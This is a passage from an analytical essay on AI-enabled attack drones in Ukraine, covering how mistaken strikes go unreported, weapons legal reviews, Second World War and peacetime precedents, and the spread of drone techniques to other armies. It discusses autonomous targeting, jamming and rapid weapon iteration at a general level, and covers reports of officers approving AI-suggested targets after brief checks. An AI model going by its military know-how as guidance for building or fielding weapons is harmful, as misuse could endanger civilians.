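When a drone fails, its crew loses an attack and may spend longer in danger. The crew in DW's report had to repeat the launch while a detector on a nearby tree scanned for Russian drones overhead. The infantry counting on the strike may suffer more, and they had no say in choosing the drone.

Helsing may lose very little if its drones disappoint, because Germany pays for thousands of those Ukraine receives and a brigade cannot simply spend that money on another product. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone* reports that by July 2025 Ukraine had used only several hundred of the 1,950 HF-1s delivered. Soldiers may have avoided them, or distribution may have been slow. A firm that depended on its customer to reorder would have wanted to find out which explanation was right.

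Soldiers also tolerate only so much failure. Ukrainian units gave up on badly supported AI kits within months in 2024, and Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Ukraine was holding off on new orders of Helsing's HX-2 drone. Helsing disputed this, saying more than six units wanted the drone and one had asked for over 1,000 more after testing it. Cheap Ukrainian drones make it easy to drop a foreign one. In November 2024 Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, said 96 per cent of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made.

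### Misses and mistaken strikes

A crew usually knows when it has missed, and has good reason to complain because a miss earns no points. A strike on the wrong target is harder to recognize because the drone destroys itself, its video may already have failed, and a burning civilian van can look much like a burning army van from above. The crew may even record the strike as a success. The HX-2's pilot told DW that the drone's software cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so an attack on an old wreck could also be counted as a hit.

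Reporting a mistake can also lead to a criminal investigation, and the people best able to report it may be dead or on the other side of the front. Russia's drones at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, for example, had no radio link to send back the result.

Developers will then tend to correct misses and neglect mistaken strikes. Suppose an update makes the software more likely to lock on to uncertain objects, and observers report one in ten mistaken strikes (an invented figure).

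| Result of 1,000 attacks | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the right target | 470 | 550 |
| Missed | 500 | 400 |
| Struck the wrong thing | 30 | 50 |
| Mistaken strikes reported | 3 | 5 |
| Recorded hits, if unreported mistakes count | 497 | 595 |

The developer sees almost 100 extra hits and two extra complaints, and will probably keep the update. But mistaken strikes have risen by two-thirds. Detecting that rise by the standards used earlier would take about 1,500 attacks per version even with perfect reporting, and more than 15,000 if only one mistake in ten is reported.

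A test range is much better at finding this kind of error, because its staff placed the objects and can record every wrong choice without anyone getting hurt. Longer testing may therefore be worth the delay for software that chooses its own targets, even when an army is right to rush a better radio to the front.

### Weapon reviews in wartime

Even during war, Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the protocol, but they do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell how carefully either country carries them out.

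A reviewer assessing a drone that selects targets has to ask whether it can reliably tell military objects from civilian ones in the places where the army means to use it. To answer that, the reviewer needs to estimate how often the drone strikes the wrong thing, which is hard to do from combat records.

Frequent updates make legal review harder. A new radio frequency probably has no legal importance, but a new list of objects to attack plainly does. Other updates are harder to judge. For example, when NORDA Dynamics extended its terminal guidance from 400 to 2,000 metres, the period when a pilot may be unable to call off the drone became up to five times as long.

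American rules depend heavily on definitions. Directive 3000.09 exempts drones from its senior review if a person selects every target and the drone has no mode for selecting its own. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's 2023 version lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

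The Pentagon is also adopting some of a wartime army's impatience with delay. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use anti-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo keeps legal reviews and specifies where to send them. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, since waiting can also kill people. But officials who have to justify every refusal but no approvals will approve more requests, including some for weapons that needed another month of testing.

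### What "combat-proven" proves

Manufacturers gain from sending a product to war even if it performs badly there. Helsing's website cites frontline use of the HX-2 as evidence of success. Litnarovych called the drone "Ukraine-proven" in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* in June 2026, a few months after the report of five hits in 14. The Fourth Law describes its own autonomy as "battle-proven". According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, its founder told a podcast that the company made a video of real strikes because an Anduril clip had shown none.

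A buyer cannot learn from any of these phrases how many drones flew, which version they were or how many hit. Ukrainian secrecy makes this hard to find out, so the seller can publish the good flights and omit the rest. Small samples can also make a product look better than it is in range tests. Germany did not disclose how many drones it fired in November. Even ten hits out of ten would be consistent with a true hit rate of about 70 per cent.

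Buyers can protect themselves by getting the full record and committing their money in stages. Two officials told Politico that the German defence ministry was taking the Ukrainian results into account. Parliament then capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required a new vote before releasing more money, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Germany's firm orders still covered only the drones for qualification.

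## What do other wars and peacetime programmes show?

The Second World War had short feedback loops, capable enemies and a high tolerance for failure, much as the war in Ukraine does now, but it lacked cheap computers. Many peacetime programmes since then have had them. Comparing that war with these programmes helps to separate what combat contributes from what technology would have made possible anyway.

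### The beams over Britain

In 1940 German bombers found their targets at night with a system called Knickebein, which German engineers had adapted from a 1930s aid for landing in poor visibility. The crew flew along one narrow radio beam and dropped their bombs where a second beam crossed it. On 5 June British listeners intercepted a message that mentioned Knickebein and the town of Kleve. According to *Beams from Germany*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, several senior officials doubted that the beams existed, and those at one meeting nearly cancelled the flights searching for them. One of those flights found the beams about two and a half weeks after the intercept.

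British transmitters then imitated part of the German signal, so crews could no longer find the middle of the beam. Germany already had a more precise system, X-Gerät, and on 6 November a bomber carrying it crashed on the English coast. Engineers examined the receiver and found that British jammers were sending the wrong tone, 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000, and that the receiver filtered it out. The correction came too late for Coventry, which nearly 500 bombers attacked on 14 November after a specialist unit had marked the target with incendiaries. The London Gazette (1948) published an official despatch on that raid. Corrected jammers disrupted a raid on Birmingham on 19 November, 13 days after the crash. When Germany introduced a third system, Britain interfered with it from the first night, and the Luftwaffe gave up radio navigation over Britain.

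Thirteen days is as short as any adaptation cycle Bronk and Watling found near Russia's best anti-drone units in 2023. So very short cycles already existed in 1940, and they did not depend on software then.

The Second World War did produce some autonomous navigation. Germany's V-1 flying bomb, first used in 1944, held its course with gyroscopes and a compass and dived when a counter showed it had flown the set distance, so it had no radio signal to jam. Germany built it partly to avoid jamming and partly because it was short of pilots and fuel. But the V-1 could hit nothing smaller than a city, and no machine of the time could have recognised a factory from the air. The pressure to do without a radio link 80 years ago produced about as much autonomy as the early Gerans had.

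### Weapons that both sides kept from the front

A capable enemy can also delay the use of a new technique. Early in the war both sides realised that aircraft could blind radar by dropping strips of metal foil, now called chaff, which return false echoes. Each side held back because it was unsure whether the other knew, according to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* adds that the British feared the Luftwaffe would copy the foil and use it against British radar. The RAF finally dropped it over Hamburg in July 1943.

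The American proximity fuze shows how much developers could achieve with little feedback from combat. Anti-aircraft gunners had previously set a timer on each shell, so a small error in the estimated range could waste the shot. The new fuze carried a tiny radio that sensed a nearby aircraft and set off the shell. It is a very early example of autonomy in a single function, in this case timing the explosion.

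Work on the VT fuze began in August 1940. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that developed it, describes how engineers first fired shells so that the radio waves reflected off water, then at an aircraft hanging from a balloon, and later at chicken-wire copies of aircraft strung between two towers. In August 1942 the cruiser USS Cleveland fired at three radio-controlled target aircraft and destroyed them all on the first day. The fuze brought down its first Japanese aircraft on 5 January 1943, so development took nearly two and a half years before producing any combat result.

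Even then, commanders limited how much could be learned from combat. At first they allowed the fuze to be used only at sea, where the enemy was unlikely to recover a dud. Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* reports that they did not approve it for use against land targets in continental Europe until October 1944. Experience in the Pacific helped correct defects before the fuze reached Europe, but the basic design came from work on the test range.

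War mattered more for money and volume. Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*, reports that 22 million fuzes were made by the end of the war, 1.8 million of them for testing, and that the unit cost fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945. Few peacetime budgets would cover firing 1.8 million test fuzes. The production figures are more believable than the combat claims, because Kolakowski wrote for the Navy establishment that tested the fuze and credits the fuze with bringing down V-2 rockets, which no gun of the period could do.

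### What wartime research left behind

The fuze was one of many projects of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which hired universities and companies to work on military problems. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that OSRD spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat have also used OSRD's archives to estimate how this spending affected invention after the war.

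NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary from an American economics research organisation, describes how Gross and Sampat matched more than 2,200 OSRD contracts to the full record of US patents. They then compared, before and after the war, places and technologies that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patents in a heavily funded field rose from 100 to 300 a year while those in a lightly funded field rose from 100 to 200. If patents in the first field would also have doubled without the extra funding, OSRD accounts for 100 of the 200 extra patents. This estimate would be wrong if the heavily funded field had been about to grow faster for some other reason. To check for that, Gross and Sampat also looked at patents in the same technologies abroad. By 1970, American patenting in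 the fields OSRD had supported was more than 50 per cent higher than in Britain and France.

*R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarises a later version of the study. Each doubling of OSRD's share of a technology cluster's patents in the 1940s was associated with 30 per cent more patents by 1970. If that relationship held throughout, a cluster with a 16 per cent share would have about 2.2 times as many patents as one with a 2 per cent share (three doublings, or 1.3³).

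Patenting surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the war ended, and then began a long rise, mainly in counties that had already been strong in those technologies. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, think the effect lasted because firms and researchers had gathered in the same places, since the effect does not seem to vary with how many government-funded patents those places produced later. It is hard to be sure of this because the military remained a major customer for radar and electronics during the Cold War.

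This is good evidence that wartime research spending can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence that fighting does. Britain and France also fought, Britain for longer than the United States, so if combat were the main cause, the gap between the countries should have been small. But Britain and France came out of the war poorer and more damaged, which probably made the gap larger than OSRD alone would have.

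War also slowed some invention. At their height, US government secrecy orders covered more than half of the patents in some sensitive fields, and in some cases 90 per cent. Gross found that firms affected by the orders turned away from patenting in those subjects unless they supplied the government, and that fewer inventors built on the hidden work.

### Did the war invent anything?

James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Once the war had begun, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." Much of OSRD's record fits this view. Scientists already understood the basic physics of radar, though not how to make it work well at very high frequencies. MIT's radar laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff, and by 1943 much of its work had moved from research to engineering and production.

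Penicillin followed a similar course. Alexander Fleming described its effect on bacteria in 1929, and a team at Oxford purified it in about 1939. Gross and Sampat report that American firms then raised monthly output from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, that was enough to treat about 425 patients a month at the start and 650,000 at the end. A parallel effort to synthesise penicillin, which was closer to basic research, failed during the war.

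Wars sometimes produce new science. In February 1940, with Britain already at war, British physicists built the first high-power cavity magnetron, the device that made compact radar practical. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction came in December 1942, only four years after the discovery of fission. But in both cases scientists did the work in laboratories with government money, and feedback from the front played little part.

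Battlefield feedback did help put inventions to use. OSRD found that soldiers who tested its devices alone often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions, so it began sending scientists into the field. Ukrainian manufacturers who send engineers to frontline units are solving the same problem.

### Rosen's case against wartime innovation

The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that major military innovation usually happens in peacetime, and that wartime innovation tends to arrive too late to matter much. Rosen defines innovation as a new way of fighting for one of an armed service's main branches, or an entirely new branch, and counts doing an accepted job better only as reform. On this definition, most changes to Ukrainian drones, such as a better antenna, are reforms.

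Rosen argues that an army has to work out what success means before it can learn from experience. The British Army first used tanks in 1916 but recognised their value only later, when it began to judge attacks by how many soldiers it lost. The US Navy quickly improved its submarine tactics in the Second World War by replacing cautious commanders, but took much longer to see how badly the loss of merchant ships was hurting Japan's economy. In peacetime, by contrast, the RAF built a system for warning and controlling its fighters before radar was ready, so it could use radar almost at once.

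Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Rosen's account describes the slow armies of the industrial age. Zhuiko worked in strategic communications for the Ukrainian armed forces, so he has a professional interest in a flattering picture. But Ukraine did set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in February 2024, only two years after the full-scale invasion, and this meets Rosen's own definition of innovation.

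Ukraine's experience challenges Rosen's timetable but fits his explanation quite well. Rosen thinks a new way of fighting survives only if the officers who practise it can rise to senior posts. Robert Brovdi, whose unit became a model for Ukraine's drone forces, took command of the whole branch in 2025. Rosen's warning about measuring success also applies to Ukraine's points scheme, which rewards confirmed hits, because hits are easier to count than their effect on the war.

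Zhuiko's example is also about organisation, not autonomy, since people still piloted most of the new branch's drones.

### Roadside bombs and the missing computer

Years of heavy jamming and fast adaptation in the contest over roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan produced almost no new machine capability. Insurgents set off many of the early bombs by radio, so American forces fitted their vehicles with jammers. The insurgents tried other radio devices, then relied more on wires and pressure plates, which jammers cannot affect. The US Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon's organisation for defeating such bombs received more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011.

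Detonating a bomb by wire avoided jamming, as a fibre-optic cable does on a drone, and kept a person in control. A bomb with a pressure plate went off when somebody stepped on it or drove over it, whether or not anyone was watching. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan repeatedly condemned these bombs because they could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Jamming had helped to remove a person from the decision to detonate, but the resulting weapon was no more capable than an old-fashioned landmine.

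The insurgents had a strong reason to avoid radio, but they had no industry that could develop recognition software and little need for it, because a buried bomb doesn't have to navigate or search. The Americans had the industry, but the insurgents could hardly jam their radio links. The Americans sent thousands of bomb-disposal robots to the two wars, and soldiers drove them by remote control. Some models could use a fibre-optic cable when radio was unreliable.

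So jamming led to little autonomy, because the side that faced it could not build much and its opponent, which could, had little reason to. In Ukraine both armies face jamming and both have industries behind them. Britain and Germany were in the same position in 1940 but got no further than autonomous navigation, so this does not explain the whole difference. Both earlier contests also lacked a small, cheap computer that could recognise objects. Neural networks became good at this only after about 2012, and chips that could run them took several more years to become cheap and light enough for small drones.

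### Nagorno-Karabakh and Gaza

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 persuaded many armies to buy drones, but it did little to advance autonomy. Remote pilots flew the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, the best-known drone of the war. Azerbaijan also used the Israeli Harop, which an operator can steer by video and which can home in on radar signals. Decades earlier, Israel had developed the Harpy, which could find and attack radars without an operator. The fighting lasted 44 days, which left little time to redesign weapons.

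The important change in Gaza since 2023 has been in how targets are chosen from intelligence data. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check each target independently.

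Israel had already used AI to suggest targets during the fighting in Gaza in 2021. If the officers' account is right, the main change after October 2023 was that commanders accepted the software's suggestions with much less checking. They did this because they wanted more targets than analysts could produce, and American forces had a similar reason for using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, against Iran in 2026. Wartime demand for speed can therefore lead people to delegate decisions even when jamming does not disrupt their communications.

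### Autonomy that advanced without combat

Self-driving cars began partly as a military project. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about 12 km of the nearly 230 km course. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 212 km course. A prize, a deadline and a public failure had given the teams a short feedback loop without a wartime enemy.

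Driverless passenger service took far longer to develop. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020. An attack drone that misses half the time may still be worth buying, but a car that makes one serious mistake in a thousand trips is unusable. The longer timeline supports the idea that tolerance for failure speeds up fielding, though city streets are also harder to drive on than desert.

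Drone racing is closer to the flying that FPV pilots do. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their system, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using an onboard camera and a small Nvidia computer. Swift had learned mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and the researchers used data from real flights to make the simulator more accurate. Fifteen wins in 25 is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 39 to 79 per cent, so the result shows that Swift could match the champions but not that it was better. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including former world champions.

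These systems flew known courses between fixed gates. They show that peacetime research could match the best pilots at fast flying, but they provide little evidence about finding a vehicle under netting.

Other peacetime projects had already tackled navigation and recognition. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars in April 2021 without satellite navigation, too far from Earth for a pilot to react in time. It tracked its movement with a downward-facing camera and a processor made for smartphones. The American LRASM anti-ship missile, which entered service in 2018, can find and recognise its assigned ship after losing GPS and its data link. Each missile costs about $3 million, several thousand times as much as an FPV drone.

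Peacetime development can also be quick when the organisers want it to be. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled fighter, the X-62A, on 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. By the end, with safety pilots on board, it was practising dogfights against a piloted F-16.

American programmes have been much slower to get drones to troops in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

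China has made progress too, although it has not fought a major war since 1979. In May 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University reported that ten palm-sized drones had flown together through a bamboo forest using only their own sensors and computers. They must have done the work before the invasion of Ukraine could influence it. In 2020 a state-owned company released video of a truck launching a swarm of attack drones. The video did not show whether the drones made any decisions for themselves, and nobody outside China knows how well such weapons would work under jamming.

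### How much would have come anyway?

The main functions in Ukraine's drones had all already worked elsewhere. The war made them cheap, adapted them to jamming and put them into large-scale use, so the main question is when this would have happened without the war.

By 2022 the necessary chips and recognition software were on sale, so cheap guided drones would have been technically possible within two or three years, but armies would probably have ordered them later. Replicator missed its target even with Ukraine as an example, and a German brigade will get the HX-2 more than two years after its unveiling. If an army had begun to take small attack drones seriously in about 2026 and then needed three years to buy them, it would have had large numbers in about 2029. The dates in the last column are rough judgements on that basis.

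| Function | Where it worked without this war | Large-scale use in Ukraine | Likely large-scale use without the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual navigation on cheap drones | Ingenuity, 2021 | By 2026 | 2027–2030 |
| Terminal guidance on cheap attack drones | Tracking on consumer drones, 2010s | 2025 | 2028–2031 |
| Target recognition on cheap attack drones | LRASM, 2018, on an expensive missile | 2026 | 2029–2032 |
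| Attacking without human approval | Harpy, by the 1990s, against radars only | Not established | Depends mainly on policy |

On these estimates, the war brought terminal guidance and target recognition forward by about three to six years. The gain for visual navigation is smaller, perhaps one to four years, because delivery drones, inspection drones and many other civilian machines need it too. The war probably made the most difference to price, because peacetime customers were already paying for guidance on missiles that cost millions, but few were asking for it on a $500 drone.

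The comparison may understate the war's effect, because almost every peacetime programme has learned from Ukraine since 2022, so some of its progress is also due to the war. Rivalry between the United States and China suggests a smaller effect. Both countries were preparing for a conflict with heavy jamming, and would have had good reason to develop such drones even if Russia had never invaded.

A war that only makes a technology arrive sooner might leave no lasting difference. If cheap guided drones would have arrived in 2029 anyway, the world could look much the same by the mid-2030s with or without the war. The OSRD study suggests that a war can instead have a lasting effect, because the engineers and firms it brings together keep producing inventions for decades. It may take a long time to find out which applies to Ukraine. American patenting in OSRD's fields fell after 1945 before it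 began to climb, so a slump in Ukrainian drone work after the war would not rule out a lasting effect.

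## How do the techniques reach other forces?

Armies outside Ukraine have acquired the war's drone techniques by buying weapons, copying wrecked ones, sending soldiers to fight and opening factories with Ukrainian firms. A finished drone can reach another army within weeks, but the habit of changing it every month is much harder to pass on.

### What moves easily?

| What travels | Usual route | How easily it moves | What tends to stay behind |
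|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Captured drones, licences | Easily | The reasons for each change |
| Components | Ordinary trade and resale | Easily, unless a supplier or government steps in | The skill of combining them |
| Software | Sale inside a drone or module | Easily with the maker's help, poorly from an encrypted wreck | The images that trained it |
| Trained people | Returning soldiers, instructors, students | Fairly easily, in small numbers | Their old suppliers and colleagues |
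| Organisational habits | Changes to purchasing, training and law | Slowly | The flow of combat results |

The ranking is a rough judgement, but the spread of the Shahed drone supports its top row. The Houthis first used the drone against Saudi Arabia in 2019 (Bondar, 2026). Russia, the United States and China have since built versions of it. American engineers worked from a captured drone, according to Kempkey and colleagues.

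Software can also spread through a supplier that works for several armies. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Palantir has a small team in Kyiv that adapts its software to frontline needs. The British army also uses Palantir's products, so an improvement made for Ukraine could reach British soldiers in an update, even if nobody in Britain had studied the problem it solves. Ukraine's agreements to let allies train models on its images are another route.

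### Why is a feedback loop harder to copy than an airframe?

An engineer can learn most of what is needed to build a Shahed by measuring a captured one's wings, taking its engine apart and looking up its chips. But the wreck doesn't show which earlier antennas failed or how the factory found out. To copy Russia's way of improving the drone, an army would need a steady supply of combat results and a factory that is free to act on them.

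Suppose a country captures a drone whose makers release a new version every two months, and needs a year to start producing a copy. The copy is then six versions behind. If the country improves it once a year, the gap grows by five versions every year. The military disadvantage may be smaller than this gap suggests, because many of the changes only counter one enemy's latest jammer, and the copying country may face a different enemy.

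Bondar similarly argues that the United States has the airframe in LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, but is "not currently structured to match" the Russian model of rapid changes driven by battlefield feedback.

Iran is a better test because it designed the Shahed and sold the technology to Russia for $1.7 billion. In March 2026, American and European officials told the Associated Press (2026) that Russia was sending drones back to Iran, including versions Russia had upgraded during the war. The officials did not know how many drones or which versions Russia was sending, and the Kremlin called such reports false.

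RUSI researcher Antonio Giustozzi said of the Iranians, "They don't need more drones. They need better drones" (*Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says*, RUSI, 2026). If the reports are right, Iran, which invented the airframe, wanted the results of more than three years of Russian changes to it. Iran would receive only the improved drones, and would still have to build its own system for improving them further.

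### From Ukraine to Western forces

In the summer of 2026, the US 2nd Marine Division flew the Hornet and an early Bumblebee at Twentynine Palms, a training base in the California desert. Naval Technology describes reconnaissance tasks, simulated attacks and a successful test of the same company's Merops interceptor against a Hornet. Colonel Thomas Short, the division's air officer, said the Marines would be "testing and collecting data before they are actually implemented as weapons systems."

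A photograph published with Rozouvan's report dates one Hornet launch there to 28 July. The launch was an experiment for the army that carried it out, but Ukraine was using the drone routinely, reportedly more than 10,000 of them in the three months that included that date.

The 2nd Marine Regiment also had no trained operators for a larger drone, the JUMP 20-X, that it tried out during the same exercise, so the manufacturer's contractors had to launch it (DefenseScoop, 2026). Simpler techniques are easier to adopt. A photograph from the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) shows a corporal firing a shotgun on a new anti-drone training course at the base. Soldiers in Ukraine also use shotguns against drones.

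Merops, an American interceptor drone shaped by Ukraine, has spread furthest. Eric Schmidt had set out to build attack drones, but his Ukrainian hosts convinced him that interceptors were a better investment, according to Defense News (2026). Ukrainian forces first used Merops in June 2024.

After drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025, the US Army sent a purchasing team within days. It bought 50 Merops systems and borrowed about $6 million of equipment, including Hornets, from the manufacturer, according to Hepburn (2026), *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank*. Hepburn works for the Army organisation that made the purchase and presents it as a triumph. In April 2026 Lithuania bought 48 interceptors, which its Ministry of National Defence calls a test batch.

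The biggest order came when American troops were under attack. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within eight days of Iran starting its drone attacks on US positions in late February 2026. At $15,000 each, they would have cost about $195 million, the price of some 65 Patriot missiles. Evidence from Ukraine had been available for about 20 months by then, but the danger to the Army's own soldiers seems to have mattered more.

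The Pentagon is also buying attack drones through a competition called Drone Dominance. The Ukrainian company SkyFall won the opening round with its Shrike 10 Fiber, which it entered through a British partner. After the second phase, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from the American start-up Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). Neros says its drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected. American forces are therefore adopting terminal guidance with the division of labour common in Ukraine.

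Joint production could share more of the feedback loop with other forces than sales do. SkyFall and the American software company Auterion plan a factory in Germany that would put Auterion's electronics and software into SkyFall's airframes. Laichter (2026) reports in *Germany backs new drone factory plan by SkyFall and Auterion* that the factory would supply Ukraine first and might later equip the German military. Britain has agreed to build Ukrainian mid- and long-range strike drones and hand them all to Ukraine, according to NV's *UK to manufacture Ukrainian mid- and long-range strike drones* (2026).

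As long as the customers are frontline units, their complaints can reach engineers in Germany and Britain. If the factories later sell mainly to armies at peace, they will keep their machines and trained workers but lose much of that feedback.

American designs are moving to Europe as well. Militarnyi's *More Than 4,000 Downed Russian Drones Prompt Merops Production in Germany* describes plans to make Merops near Munich.

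Ukraine limits its exports under a framework that Zelensky announced in April 2026, which gives Ukrainian forces first claim on production and allows only the surplus to go abroad. The national security council was still giving Ukrainian forces priority in November, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine and Lithuania keep interceptor drones and joint ventures on their defense*. The United States has also passed up a chance to learn, by declining a Ukrainian request in August 2025 for help scaling up interceptor production.

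### Exchange among Russia, Iran, North Korea and China

Russia began as a customer for Iran's Shahed drones. C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* uses leaked data to trace how the two countries moved Shahed production to Russia. Visits between the two countries also covered other parts of the arms industry, and the relationship outlasted the drone project. Lamson and Notte (2025) judged that by September of that year, Russia's reliance on Iran had passed its peak and Iran depended far more on Russia than Russia did on Iran.

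Students now take some of the expertise to Iran. RFE/RL's *From Russia With Expertise* finds that Iranians at Russian universities often work on projects with military applications, and that some later join organisations linked to Iran's armed forces. The number of Iranian students in Russia has jumped during the war. A graduate can adapt a method to Iranian parts, a skill Iran does not gain from a shipment of finished drones.

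North Korea has learned by fighting alongside Russia. About 12,000 of its soldiers have supported Russia in the Kursk region since October 2024, according to RUSI's *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence*, a guest commentary by John Hemmings. They began with direct charges and had suffered about 3,000 casualties by February 2025. They later connected reconnaissance drones to their artillery, which cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from hours to minutes. North Korea has since rewritten its combat manuals and added footage from Kursk to its training.

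North Korea is the clearest case of organisational habits moving to another army, and the transfer came only after heavy losses. These habits concern how soldiers use drones, though. Hemmings says North Korea is pursuing AI-assisted targeting and autonomy, but that doesn't show that Russia has given it the software.

North Korea is also gaining experience in production. Safronov (2026) reports in *12,000 North Korean Workers Sent to Russia to Help Produce Shahed Drones* that it has sent 12,000 workers to assemble drones at Alabuga. CSIS (2026) expects any North Korean involvement there to expose Pyongyang to Russia's wartime production methods. People who assemble drones can learn how to run a factory without learning how to write guidance software. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Volodymyr Zelensky*, Zelensky has said that Russia may also have shared jet-drone technology. Ukraine has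 an interest in alarming North Korea's neighbours, so the claim needs support from other sources.

China's best-documented role is as a supplier. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that it provides 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They also describe the four countries as a learning community that exchanges battlefield lessons, but there is much less public evidence of what China has learned in return than of what it sells.

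### Armed groups and cartels

Armed groups can learn from a war by sending members to it or by receiving help from a state. Kempkey and colleagues argue that, unlike a download, both routes provide practical knowledge of how to use a weapon while an opponent is trying to stop it. They conclude that these routes have so far spread human skill but not AI knowledge.

The growth in cartel drone attacks in Mexico is weak evidence that techniques spread there from Ukraine. Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating in 2025 whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Mexico had 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first six months of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute this rise to the reported infiltration. The increase from 5 to 107 came before Russia's full-scale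 invasion, so the cartels had already learned to use drones elsewhere.

Ukraine reportedly sent the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators before the group overthrew the government in December 2024. The group had been making its own drones since 2019, and according to the same reporting, the Ukrainian help played only a modest role.

AI may not have followed partly because these groups have had little need for it. A good pilot can do better than terminal guidance under light jamming, and cartels seldom face anything like Russian electronic warfare. That could change if police and armies start jamming more heavily. Guidance software can also spread without veterans once it is built into commercial products. Kempkey and colleagues expect battlefield skills to make attacks more likely to succeed, and consider more destructive attacks a realistic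 possibility if AI begins to spread by the same routes. They have moderate confidence in this because nobody has yet observed AI spreading that way.

### Does the spread make great-power war likelier?

Kempkey and colleagues argued in August 2026 that smaller wars serve as testing grounds that speed up the development and spread of military AI, and that rivals who see the results then spend more on similar weapons. That competition could raise the risk of war between great powers in several ways. If leaders think AI favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. Arms races have also been most dangerous between existing rivals, and the United States and China are already rivals.

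The authors are almost certain only about the beginning of this chain. They treat the effect on the chance of great-power war as "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". (They make a separate and more speculative argument about losing control of AI.)

Their confidence in the spread of these weapons is well founded. The evidence on development is weaker than "close to certain" suggests, because their examples mostly show AI in use during the war, and much of that AI would probably have arrived some years later without the war.

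They also concede several objections to the rest of the chain. Cheap drones in Ukraine have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, which helps the defender and could make war less attractive. Arms races do not reliably lead to war.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in 2021 that "arms race" is the wrong label for military competition in AI. AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count the way they count warships, and military spending on it fell far short of the abnormal growth that marks an arms race. He saw an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe.

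Spending has grown since then, and Defense Secretary Hegseth told Congress in spring 2026 that American drone spending would reach at least $54 billion in the 2027 fiscal year. But a drone budget also pays for motors, warheads and factories, so the figure does not refute Scharre's point about AI. A security dilemma can also be dangerous, and the choice of label would not make a crisis between the United States and China any safer.

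The size of the effect matters more than its label. If the lessons from Ukraine raised the yearly chance of a great-power war from 1 per cent to 1.02 per cent, few governments would change their plans. If the chance rose to 2 per cent, they should. Kempkey and colleagues state that they judge the direction of a change, not its size.

### Would the lessons hold in the Pacific?

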